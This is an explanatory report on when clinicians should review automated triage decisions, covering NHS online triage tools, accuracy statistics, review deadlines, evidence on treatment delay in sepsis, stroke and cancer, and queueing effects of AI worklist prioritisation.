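# Human Review in Automated Clinical Triage: When a Pathway Acts Before a Clinician Has Looked

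## How automated triage works and where clinicians enter

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency and by the kind of care they need, without diagnosing them. A nurse can send one patient straight to a bed and another to the waiting room without knowing what is wrong with either. Receptionists, telephone operators, pharmacists and doctors also triage patients, and a growing number of them use software to do it.

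In automated triage, a program does part of the work of sorting patients. It collects answers or measurements, works out how urgent the case is and, in many systems, starts a next step, such as an appointment, a place in a queue, a referral or a message advising the patient to stay at home. The steps that follow a triage result are called the pathway, and the output or score that makes the system start one of them is called the trigger. A clinician may look at the case before the pathway starts, some days into it, or not at all.

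### One request, from form to appointment

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman in England opens her general practice's online form at 5 p.m. on a Monday and writes that her chest has felt tight on the stairs for three days.

The first step is intake, in which the patient answers questions on a form. On some forms the questions are the same for everyone. On others each question depends on the last answer, as in the triage tool now being introduced in the NHS App (the patient app of England's National Health Service), according to NHS England's July 2026 press release, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. Software then scores her answers as a number or a category. Third, a rule assigns an urgency, such as "same day" or "within two weeks". The fourth step, routing, selects the service, which might be a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacist or an emergency department.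 Nothing changes for the patient until the fifth step, action, when she is given an appointment, receives a message on her phone, or has her request moved up a staff member's queue. The sixth step is clinician review, in which a qualified person reads what she wrote and accepts or changes the result.

The order of the last two steps varies between systems. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*, a promotional page, describes both orders. Usually, the request goes to the practice's inbox, and a receptionist or doctor triages it, with a target of 24 hours. The woman gets no appointment until a person has read her request, which could be late on Tuesday. At a practice that uses Rapid Health's Smart Triage, software triages her request immediately on Monday and, if it finds that she needs an appointment, lets her book one herself. Patients who book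 this way typically choose a slot three to seven days ahead. If the software has wrongly graded her tight chest as routine, the first clinician to consider it may be the one she sees the following week.

More than 200 practices and practice networks, with around three million patients, use Smart Triage, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. That is roughly one registered patient in twenty. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation by Oxford University and RAND Europe, states that final decisions in AI-enabled triage remain subject to human review and that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS. The patient numbers are consistent with the second claim, but the first is harder to reconcile with patients booking appointments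 based on the software's grade, unless the appointment itself counts as the review.

The NHS App's own tool uses both routes, either directing the patient to a service or giving clinicians the information to set priorities. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. Clinicians will review all of its advice during the trial and can override it, according to UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*. But a patient whom the app sends to a pharmacy in the evening may have gone there before any clinician opens the record. A triage service therefore needs to set a review threshold (the rule for which cases a clinician must review, and whether before or after the pathway acts) and know the review deadline, the latest moment at which a review can still prevent harm.

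### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest kind of tool is the rule-based questionnaire. Its designers write the questions, branches and outcomes in advance, so the same answers always lead to the same result and an auditor can retrace the path. NHS 111, England's urgent-care telephone and web service, uses a rule-based system called NHS Pathways. Shaw and colleagues note that when information is limited, such systems may over-triage as a precaution, assigning a higher urgency or more intensive care than the patient's condition needs.

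Developers build a machine-learning score by fitting a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model then estimates, for example, each new patient's probability of admission to hospital. The score can trigger an action only once someone has chosen a cut-off. Because no one wrote the model's rules by hand, an odd result is harder to explain. The score may also work less well on current patients than it did on patients from a decade ago.

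Language models accept free text. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that treats "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina, which would help patients who do not know the standard terms. But the results are somewhat less predictable, since two wordings of the same complaint can get different answers. Developers can also connect a language model to other software to look up records, retrieve guidelines and carry out tasks in sequence. In an opinion article, *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic call the distinction between recommending an action and executing it critical, and want explicit human approval before any high-impact step. The distinction applies equally to older tools, because even a plain questionnaire executes an action when it books an appointment, while a language model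 that only drafts a note for a GP does not.

Many AI-enabled triage systems combine machine learning with hand-written clinical rules. After preliminary talks with 20 clinicians, officials, suppliers and others, Shaw and colleagues report that it can be difficult to judge from advertising how robust a tool is. Alamoudi and colleagues point out that some online consultation systems contain no AI.

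### Where the tools run

General practice uses online forms, while NHS 111 handles telephone calls in two stages, described in detail in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025). In the first stage, an operator without clinical training goes through the NHS Pathways questions. About 24 per cent of calls then go directly to emergency care, about 15 per cent are assessed as suitable for self-care, and about half pass to an urgent-care provider. There, a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls the patient back and gives the case a second read (a clinician's check of a case the system has already classified).

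In emergency departments, a nurse normally grades each patient's urgency in person, and software may suggest a grade from the vital signs and medical record. Imaging departments use programs that check each scan as soon as it is taken and move those with a suspected bleed or clot to the top of the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the program changes only how long each one waits. On hospital wards, alert systems recalculate a patient's risk whenever staff enter a new measurement, and they page a nurse or doctor when the risk crosses a set threshold.

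### What the accuracy figures mean

Four measures recur in studies of triage tools, and all four can be calculated from one small table. In a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 patients send in requests, 10 of them have a dangerous condition, and a tool flags some requests as urgent.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the request | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Tool does not flag it | 1 | 891 | 892 |
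| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 9 of 10, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, 891 of 990, also 90 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 9 of 108, or about 8 per cent. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients without the condition, 891 of 892, or 99.9 per cent.

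So a tool that is "90 per cent accurate" on both of the first two measures raises eleven false alarms for every true one. The arithmetic is simple. A tenth of a very large healthy group outnumbers nine tenths of a very small ill one. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where PPV is the positive predictive value and prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. Give the same tool 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, and it flags 90 of them along with 90 healthy people, so that half its alarms are true. The tool is the same in both cases. To reach one true alarm in two at the original prevalence of 1 per cent, with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.1 per cent.

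Negative predictive value can mislead in the other direction. A tool that never flagged anybody would score 99.0 per cent on it in this population while missing all ten patients. Developers often also quote the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Alamoudi and colleagues give typical values of 0.82 to 0.94 for AI triage. The measure does not account for how rare the condition is, so a practice cannot use it alone to predict how many false alarms it will get.

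NHS 111 is a real example of high sensitivity with a low positive predictive value. Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 that went through both the operators' rule-based stage and the clinicians' stage, and checked which callers attended an emergency department in the next 24 hours. With "care within six hours" or sooner as the cut-off, the operators' stage identified 93.5 per cent of those who attended and the clinicians' stage 80.4 per cent. But of the 70,428 calls that operators graded "within two hours" or sooner, only 20.8 per cent led to attendance, barely above the rate of about 19 per cent for the whole sample. Of the 19,984 calls that clinicians graded as equally urgent, 46.0 per cent led to attendance.

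However, of the 3,003 callers whom emergency departments later judged to need immediate or very urgent care, the operators had placed 52.5 per cent in the "within one hour" band and the clinicians only 23.2 per cent. Both comparisons are imperfect, because callers are more likely to go to hospital if a clinician has just told them to, and because the clinicians also used decision software. Still, the second review in this case removed many false alarms but also lowered the priority of some callers who needed urgent care.

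### Why services automate

English practices received about 2.7 million requests through online consultation systems in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to official data that Alamoudi and colleagues reproduce. The most recent monthly release, NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026), lists 9.5 million requests, including 6.1 million clinical ones. These counts are rough. For July, three suppliers sent only partial data and a new one reported for the first time. The total for May was 8.0 million, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (2026).

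The rise is partly due to NHS England's requirement, since October 2025, that practices keep their online systems open throughout core hours. *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, an independent analysis of the official data up to February 2026, concludes that visible demand grew overall instead of just moving from the telephone to the web. Practices delivered 388 million appointments in a year and dealt with 83 million online requests on top, according to Pulse's *GPs deliver another record number of appointments, NHSE figures show*.

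The July figure works out at about 1,000 clinical requests per practice, or about 44 each working day, and someone has to read them all. If each took three minutes to sort, which is a guess, the work would take more than two hours a day. GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that staff now spend so much time going through online requests that practices can offer fewer face-to-face appointments. Alamoudi and colleagues add that the primary care workforce has not grown as fast as demand.

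The best argument for automation is probably the delay before anyone reads a request. Under a 24-hour target, a message about chest pain can sit unread for most of a day alongside one about a repeat prescription. Software can sort them on arrival.

Evidence that the tools deliver the promised relief is weaker. NHS England credits the NHS App tool with a 29 per cent fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at one Sussex practice. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* traces that figure to an internal evaluation that Trust the Evidence had been unable to obtain. The evaluation compared December to April in one winter with the same months a year later. The requirement to keep online systems open came into force between the two periods, so the tool may not account for the whole fall.

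### How often people get it wrong

Nurses also often make errors when they triage without automation. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments of one Californian health system between 2016 and 2020. Nurses there sorted patients into five levels with the Emergency Severity Index, a paper-style algorithm that leaves much to the nurse's judgement and that more than 70 per cent of US emergency departments use. They mistriaged 32.2 per cent of visits, over-triaging 28.9 per cent and under-triaging 3.3 per cent. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition needs. The nurses missed about one in three critically ill patients (a sensitivity of 66 per cent).

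The study judged each grade by the care the patient went on to receive. For instance, a mid-level patient who later needed a life-saving intervention counted as under-triaged, and one who used fewer than two kinds of test or treatment counted as over-triaged. This standard is severe because it judges the nurse on facts that emerged hours later. But clinicians who read 200 of the records without seeing the study's verdict agreed with it in 96 per cent of cases. Rates of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals.

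Human triage errors also delay care. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta waited 33 minutes longer for a medication order than correctly triaged ones.

How these error rates for human triage compare with those of software is, as Shaw and colleagues say, a matter for further research. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reports under-triage of 2 to 17.2 per cent across studies and over-triage of 8 to 29 per cent. But the lowest under-triage rate may reflect a stricter definition, tied to harm, and people who fill in a form at home differ from those who arrive at an emergency department. Of the 22 studies of AI-supported triage that Alamoudi and colleagues tabulate, 19 took place in emergency or hospital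 settings and none used real patient data from routine general practice.

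## What a review threshold is and when review comes too late

A review threshold is a rule that determines, from what the service knows about a case at the moment of the trigger, whether a clinician must review the case before the pathway acts, must review it afterwards by a stated time, or does not need to review it. The rule may use a score or a category such as "every child under two" or "any case the program could not grade". It has to include a deadline because even a careful, correct review can come too late to help.

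Other thresholds can look similar to a review threshold. Suppose a hospital ward runs a program that estimates each patient's chance of having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The program pages a nurse when the estimate passes 5 per cent, which is the alert threshold. The ward's doctors think antibiotics are worth giving once the chance reaches 20 per cent, because above that level the expected benefit outweighs the side effects. This is the treatment threshold, which would exist even without the program. (Both percentages are invented.) The review threshold might then be that a doctor sees every patient above 5 per cent before any antibiotic is given, except that a nurse may give the first dose at once if the patient's blood pressure has collapsed, and a doctor reviews that patient within the hour.

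A hospital that confuses alerts with review can believe it has a safeguard when it only has a way to notify staff. If nobody has a duty to answer an alert, the case has not been reviewed, however low the alert threshold is.

A program's degree of autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person, is separate from whether and when a clinician reviews its actions. Two practices can let the same software book appointments unaided, but in one a GP reads every booking the next morning, and in the other nobody does. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide such differences. It asks developers to report separately what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves or overrides it.

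### Four arrangements

A service can combine clinicians and software in four ways, and it can use different ones for different patients.

| Arrangement | What happens | Poursoltan and colleagues | PHTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Nothing reaches the patient until a clinician agrees | Human-in-the-loop | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Review after action | The program acts, and a clinician checks every case within a set time | Human-on-the-loop | No equivalent |
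| Review of exceptions | The program acts, and a clinician sees only cases that meet set criteria | Human-on-the-loop or automated | Level 3 |
| No review | No clinician looks at the individual case | No exact equivalent | Level 4 |

The third column comes from *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating predictive and generative AI in hospitals. Its "human-on-the-loop" class covers any system that acts before staff review the case, whether they review every case or only flagged or sampled ones, although these offer very different assurances of safety. Even its "automated" class includes a way for difficult cases to reach a person, so a service with no review at all falls outside that class.

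The last column comes from PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology. After a workshop in November 2025, PHTI graded the autonomy of AI prescribing for high blood pressure. At level 2, a clinician must approve each change of dose. At level 3, the AI tells patients to change their dose, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety limit. Level 4 has no clinician oversight, and PHTI calls it hypothetical because no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration works that way.

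Older terms for human oversight fit less well. The European Commission's expert group on AI used human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command in its ethics guidelines, as *Let Me Take Over* recounts. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, a study of personnel management, takes human-on-the-loop to mean that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it while it runs, which need not involve anyone checking individual cases. The same study ranks human-in-the-loop, where a person authorises every decision, as the lowest of its three levels of oversight. If a supplier promises "a human on the loop", the buyer therefore still doesn't know which cases, if any, that person will read, or when.

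One published scale does include time. The sixth of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of autonomy, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises, gives the user a fixed period to veto the machine's choice. A veto period counts as review before action only if the pathway stops when the clinician doesn't respond. At this level, the program goes ahead when the period runs out, so a case gets no review if the clinician is too busy to look at it in time.

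Review of exceptions also has a weakness, because it relies on the program to flag the cases it gets wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues mention models that return "I don't know" when their training data poorly represent the patient. This helps with unusual patients, but much less with an ordinary-looking patient whose grade is wrong but assigned with high confidence, or with one whose form had no question about the symptom that mattered.

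The term "review threshold" already appears in neighbouring fields. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, suggest that before launch, services sort AI exercise advice into what they can release with standard safeguards, what a professional must confirm, and what triggers referral. They present this as a proposal that has not yet been validated, and they do not say how long the professional may take.

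### The time line and its condition

Four moments matter in any automated case: when the trigger fires (T), when the pathway acts (A), when a clinician finishes the review (R), and when the harm from a wrong result can no longer be undone (H).

A reviewer who spots an error at R has not yet helped anybody. Someone still has to reach the patient, cancel what the program started and get the right care under way. Call the time this takes u. The patient is out of danger only at R + u, so the review works only if

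R + u ≤ H.

The review deadline is therefore H − u. Since R is the trigger time plus the wait in the reviewer's queue (w) plus the reading time (r), the longest a case can safely wait is

w = H − T − u − r.

Suppose the software graded the hypothetical woman who reported a tight chest at 5 p.m. on Monday as routine, and she will have a heart attack at noon on Tuesday. Reading her form would take five minutes, and phoning her and getting her to hospital would take two hours, so a clinician must open the form by 9.55 a.m. on Tuesday to get her there by noon. A practice with a 24-hour review target could open it at 5 p.m. that day and still meet its target, about seven hours too late.

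The time of action, A, does not appear in the condition, but it affects both H and u. Before a nurse gives a drug, reversing the decision means cancelling an order, but once the drug has been given, reversal may be impossible.

Nobody knows H for a particular patient, so a service has to assume a value for each kind of complaint. The average is the wrong one to choose, because the review is there to catch the patients who deteriorate fastest. The average is also wrong for w, because a queue with an average wait of two hours can still hold some forms overnight or through a bank holiday weekend. A sensible test compares the longest waits in the queue with H for the patients who deteriorate fastest.

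H is also a simplification for many illnesses, because the chance to help shrinks gradually rather than ending at one moment. The service must then decide how much of that chance it will accept losing, and H is the moment when that much has been lost.

### Waiting is also an action

If a program puts an urgent patient in a routine queue, it acts when it assigns the queue, so A equals T. The patient loses time from then on, and a review next week would come after the action. Reversing the action here means starting urgent care, and the condition applies as before.

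Holding a case for review has the same effect, because a patient who needs treatment goes without it until the reviewer responds. The condition therefore has to hold both for the patient whom the pathway would wrongly treat and for the patient whose treatment the review delays. Review before action is easy to defend when both deadlines are generous, but it causes harm when the second patient needs treatment sooner than any reviewer could respond.

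The deadline for reviewing a low triage grade should depend on the most dangerous condition that the patient's answers leave reasonably possible. Many services would naturally ask clinicians to check "urgent" results within an hour and "routine" results within a week. Under that schedule, patients with urgent illnesses who are wrongly graded "routine" wait longest for the check that might catch the error, even though how soon they need it depends on their illness and not on their grade.

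### How fast the chance to help disappears

Sepsis is the most heavily studied case and the most disputed. In 2006 Kumar reported that, among 2,154 patients with septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure), survival fell by an average of 7.6 per cent for each hour without antibiotics. *Sepsis Stewardship* credits this result with shaping every guideline since. Later estimates are far smaller. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* found that the odds of death rose by 4 per cent per hour, so one hour's delay would raise a patient's risk of dying from 20 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

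Pak, Young and colleagues, in *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, criticise how researchers arrived at such hourly figures. Many studies adjusted for few differences between patients, included patients who waited a very long time, mixed sepsis with septic shock, and assumed that every hour of delay adds the same risk. The first problem is perhaps the most serious. A patient with fever and an obvious infection gets antibiotics quickly, while one with vague stomach pain waits, and may be more likely to die for other reasons. Data from one Taiwanese hospital suggest how large such differences can be. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report that 35.9 per cent of patients treated within an hour died, against 47.4 per cent of the rest. After adjustment, early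 treatment was associated with a hazard of death only about 6 per cent lower, and the risk rose more noticeably after three hours.

Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026) made the best recent attempt to meet the objection in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*. They followed 29,647 adults at 67 Michigan hospitals and adjusted for their symptoms on arrival. Antibiotics counted as timely within three hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure and within five hours for others. Thirty-day mortality was 18.9 per cent with timely antibiotics and 21.0 per cent with delayed ones. When they excluded patients who had received no antibiotic within 12 hours, the gap shrank from 2.1 percentage points to about 1.5, which suggests that Pak and colleagues were right to worry about very long delays.

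The mortality gap between timely and delayed treatment was clear in patients with normal blood pressure (15.2 against 17.3 per cent) but not statistically significant in those with low blood pressure (32.1 against 32.9), the reverse of what most earlier work would predict. Conlon and colleagues think the three-hour cut-off was too coarse for the sicker group, most of whom got antibiotics fairly soon. When they treated time as continuous, mortality in that group climbed steeply between the first hour and the sixth. In the group with normal blood pressure, the typical delayed patient waited about 5.4 hours longer than the typical timely one, so the difference in mortality comes to roughly 0.4 percentage points an hour. This estimate is crude but close to what the 4 per cent rise in odds implies.

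*Effect of the 1-h bundle on mortality in patients with suspected sepsis* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which 23 emergency departments in France and Spain switched to a one-hour treatment package. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 113 minutes to 40, and hospital mortality was 12.1 per cent with the package and 12.6 per cent without it. The trial was too imprecise to show whether the hour matters, though it has been read as evidence that it does not. At 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points an hour, treating patients 73 minutes sooner would lower mortality by about half a point, while the confidence interval ran from 5.1 points lower to 4.2 points higher. The result does count against an effect as large as Kumar's across everyone with suspected sepsis. A later analysis of the same patients, reported in EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk*, linked waits of more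 than an hour to higher mortality, but it compared patients by the wait they actually had and so lost the protection of randomisation.

It is still unclear whether each hour of delay in giving antibiotics harms sepsis patients who are not in shock. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* found an effect of each hour's delay in patients with shock and none in patients without it. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control in adults* found harm from delay in both groups. The answer may depend partly on how certain the diagnosis is. Among patients without early shock in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, timing made no difference when sepsis was only possible, but those with probable sepsis did best when they received antibiotics within an hour.

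The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes the main international guideline, sets much the same limits. It recommends giving antibiotics, ideally within an hour of recognition, when shock is present or sepsis is probable. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion if the concern persists. It rates the certainty of the evidence for each limit as very low.

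The dispute over how much each hour of delay raises mortality matters less to the design of a review than its intensity suggests. At 0.4 percentage points an hour, a five-minute check would lead to about one extra death in 3,000 patients, and a four-hour queue to about one in 60. Even if 7.6 points an hour were right for septic shock, a five-minute check would lead to about one extra death in 160 patients, and would be justified only if it caught serious errors more often than that. Most of the delay probably comes earlier, before staff order treatment. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* found that this period was longer than the time from order to treatment. A program that recognised sepsis sooner could therefore save more time than a brief review takes.

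For stroke, randomised trials give a firmer rate. Emberson and colleagues, in *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity on the effects of intravenous thrombolysis* (2014), pooled trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. Among patients treated within three hours of the first symptoms, 33 per cent recovered with little or no disability, against 23 per cent without the drug. Between three and four and a half hours, the figures were 35 and 30 per cent. After four and a half hours, they were 33 and 31 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The journey to hospital and the brain scan take up much of the first three hours, so a reviewer has only minutes. The review is still necessary, because the drug can be fatal if the stroke is caused by a bleed rather than a clot. Hospitals therefore have a team ready before the patient arrives, which reduces w to almost nothing.

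Delay usually does harm more slowly in suspected cancer. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) pooled observational studies and found that each four-week delay before surgery was associated with a 6 to 8 per cent higher risk of death. If 20 in 100 patients would have died without the delay, that means about one more death. These studies are also confounded, possibly in the opposite direction, because doctors tend to hurry the patients who look worst. At this rate, a clinician who takes two days to check a referral adds very little to the patient's risk. The danger is a wrong result that nobody checks, because a patient with early cancer may feel well for months and have no reason to complain.

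### What can be undone

How late a review may come depends heavily on what the pathway has done. A step is fully reversible if staff can cancel it quickly and leave the patient no worse off, as with a referral still waiting in an outbox. It is partly reversible if staff can stop it but can't undo part of it, such as a needless night in hospital or the radiation from a scan. For an irreversible step, such as an operation or an injection, no value of u satisfies the condition, so review can prevent harm only if it comes before the step.

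A step can move from one class of reversibility to another within hours. A message advising a patient to stay at home is freely reversible until she reads it and cancels her lift to the hospital. Software designers also tend to judge reversibility by what the system can undo. Cancelling a booking takes one click, but it doesn't restore the two weeks a patient has already spent waiting for the appointment.

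### Four hard cases

An automated external defibrillator seems at first to break the definition. A bystander sticks its pads on someone who has collapsed, and the machine analyses the heart rhythm. If it finds one that a shock can correct, it delivers the shock or tells the bystander to press a button. Resuscitation guidelines commonly put the fall in survival at 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without a shock or chest compressions. If the ambulance takes eight minutes, the reviewer would arrive after most of the patient's chance of survival had gone. A shock also cannot be undone, so reviewing it later cannot help that patient.

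Nobody can review the individual case in time, so the right review threshold for the defibrillator is "none". Checking has to happen before the emergency, when engineers test the machine on recorded rhythms, and after it, when clinicians study the stored recording to help the next patient. The bystander presses the button to make sure nobody is touching the patient and has no view on the rhythm, so the press is not a review. The arrangement is defensible because of two conditions that very few triage decisions meet. The machine does one narrow thing, and its patients, if the bystander has followed the instructions, are unresponsive, not breathing normally and almost certain to die if nobody acts.

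The first dose of an antibiotic also cannot be undone, but the rest of the course can be stopped. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections* lists kidney damage, allergic reactions and *Clostridioides difficile* infection of the gut as possible harms of unnecessary antibiotics. For a patient in shock, timely review means that a nurse or doctor checks for allergy in the minute before the injection, and a doctor reconsiders the diagnosis before the second dose is due. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells clinicians to keep re-evaluating such patients and to stop the antibiotics if another cause emerges. For a patient with possible sepsis and no shock, the full review should happen before the first dose and within the three hours. The same alert can therefore need different review thresholds, depending on the patient's blood pressure.

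When a program automatically books an appointment two weeks away, the booking is easy to change, but time lost waiting cannot be recovered. If the request is for a repeat check of well-controlled blood pressure, the appointment itself is a timely review. If it is about a changing mole, a clinician should read it within a few days, while there is still time to offer an earlier appointment. If the patient reports chest tightness on the stairs, reading the request the next morning may already be too late, and the program should not have offered a slot two weeks away without a clinician's agreement. The appointment counts as the review only when H − u falls after the appointment date.

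The discharge letter is probably the strongest case of the four for review before action, even though it looks harmless. It ends the pathway, so there is no later appointment at which someone might notice a mistake, and it tells the patient not to worry. To reverse a wrong discharge, staff must discover the error and then persuade a reassured patient to come back, but holding the letter for two days harms almost nobody. If a service sends such letters before review, for instance to people whose skin lesions a program has graded as benign, a clinician should check every one within days, while staff can still phone the patient and restore their original place in the queue.

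## Delay caused by a wrongly low priority

Software that only sorts a worklist can delay care for urgent patients, although it seems like the safest kind of automated triage because no patient is refused care and a clinician still reads every case. Clinicians read one case at a time, so moving one patient forward in the queue moves others back. If the software misses an urgent patient, that patient waits longer than they would have without it.

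### One reader and one queue

The extra delay depends on how busy the clinician is and how many cases the software flags. Suppose one clinician reads requests that arrive at random, at an average of 5 an hour. Each takes 10 minutes to read on average, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The clinician could finish 6 cases an hour, and so is busy five sixths of the time.

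Six slots for five cases may sound like enough to prevent a queue. It isn't, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and one long case holds up everyone behind it. If the clinician takes cases in order of arrival, the mean wait before reading starts is

W = ρ ÷ (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of arrivals an hour, μ is the number of cases the clinician can finish in an hour, and ρ is λ ÷ μ, the share of time the clinician is busy. With these numbers, W is five sixths of an hour, or 50 minutes.

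Now suppose software flags some cases as urgent. The clinician finishes the case in hand, then reads any flagged cases, and takes an unflagged one only when no flagged case is waiting. If flagged cases take up a share f of the clinician's time, the mean waits become

flagged: W × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − f)

unflagged: W ÷ (1 − f).

If the software flags 20 per cent of cases, f is 20 per cent of five sixths, or one sixth. If it flags half of them, f is five twelfths.

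| Share of cases flagged | Mean wait, flagged | Mean wait, unflagged | Unflagged cases that wait over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 minutes | 11% |
| 20% | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 16% |
| 50% | 14 minutes | 86 minutes | about 25% |

The mean wait across all patients is 50 minutes in every row, because changing the order creates no extra reading time. Moving flagged patients forward therefore makes an urgent patient whom the software misses wait longer. At 20 per cent flagged, that patient waits ten minutes longer on average than with no software, and at 50 per cent, 36 minutes longer. The last column matters more if the patient needs a clinician within two hours, since the chance of missing that deadline rises from about one in nine with no software to one in six at 20 per cent flagged and one in four at 50 per cent.

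The average wait for urgent patients can fall even when many of them wait longer. If the software flags 20 per cent of cases and catches nine in ten urgent ones, the mean wait for urgent patients falls from 50 minutes to 15, a large benefit that most services would be right to want. But if it flagged 20 per cent of cases and caught only 30 per cent of the urgent ones, the mean would still fall, to 45 minutes, even though seven in ten urgent patients would wait longer than before. The mean falls whenever the software flags a larger share of urgent cases than of all cases, so a shorter mean wait for urgent patients shows only that the tool performs better than chance.

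The delay caused by a miss also rises steeply with workload. At 3 cases an hour, the mean wait without software is 10 minutes, and flagging 20 per cent of cases adds about one minute for unflagged patients. At 5.7 cases an hour, the mean wait without software is over three hours, and flagging adds about 45 minutes. An error rate that is nearly harmless in a quiet department is therefore risky in one that has fallen behind, and departments that have fallen behind have the most reason to buy the software.

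Published models of imaging software have the same structure with more detail. In *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), emergencies can interrupt the radiologist at any time, images that the AI labels positive come next, and the rest come last. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to several programs working on one reading list. It identifies a risk not only to patients whom a program misses but also to those with an urgent condition that no program looks for. One of its simulations covers patients with bleeding around the brain in a department whose software looks for other diseases. The software's accuracy figures would not include these patients, so a hospital could buy a nearly perfect clot detector and still delay the reading of bleeds.

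Measuring the effect in a working hospital is harder than calculating it. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared the queue model with real data on software that checks scans for blood clots in the lungs. The hospital's system recorded when radiologists closed each scan but not when they opened it, so the study had to use the time between closures as the reading time. The model also assumes that radiologists read at the same speed with or without AI.

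### Trials of prioritised reading

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues reported LungIMPACT, the largest trial of prioritised reading, in March 2026 in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Five English hospital trusts ran a machine-learning program on chest X-rays requested by GPs. On randomly chosen days, the program alerted staff to X-rays it classed as abnormal so that they could report those first. On the other days it did not affect the order, but the person writing the report could see its findings on every day of the trial. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, after which 558 patients were diagnosed with lung cancer.

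Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the gain was uneven. On prioritised days, the fastest quarter of reports arrived within about 7 hours instead of 16, while the slowest quarter took more than 93 hours, compared with 99. These figures combine flagged and unflagged X-rays, so they don't show how long a patient waited if the program wrongly passed their X-ray as normal.

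Prioritisation did not measurably change later steps in the pathway. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without. The confidence interval for diagnosis includes a difference of about a week in either direction. Woznitza and colleagues attribute the result largely to limited capacity. They cite national figures showing a median wait of 15 days for a chest CT, so a patient whose report arrives half a day sooner mostly waits that much longer for the scanner. They conclude that services should not use AI to reorder these X-rays.

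The same reasoning applies to patients the program puts at the back of the queue. If getting the report 13 hours sooner does not lead to an earlier diagnosis, getting it 13 hours later probably does little harm. This does not hold for a bleed in the brain, because the patient may not have a later wait for a scanner that would make up for the delay.

An unplanned analysis compared the patients with cancer by what the program and the human reader had each reported. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal, and 50 days for the 22 patients whose X-ray the reader called abnormal and the program called normal. The low priority may not explain this difference, which was not statistically significant. The analysis also included days when the program had no effect on the queue, and tumours that software overlooks may be harder to diagnose anyway. The longest times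 followed a normal report from the human reader, at 106 days when the program had called the X-ray abnormal and 177 days when it had also called it normal. These figures suggest that the content of a report matters far more here than its place in the queue, although few of the cases where the program and the reader disagreed were clear human errors.

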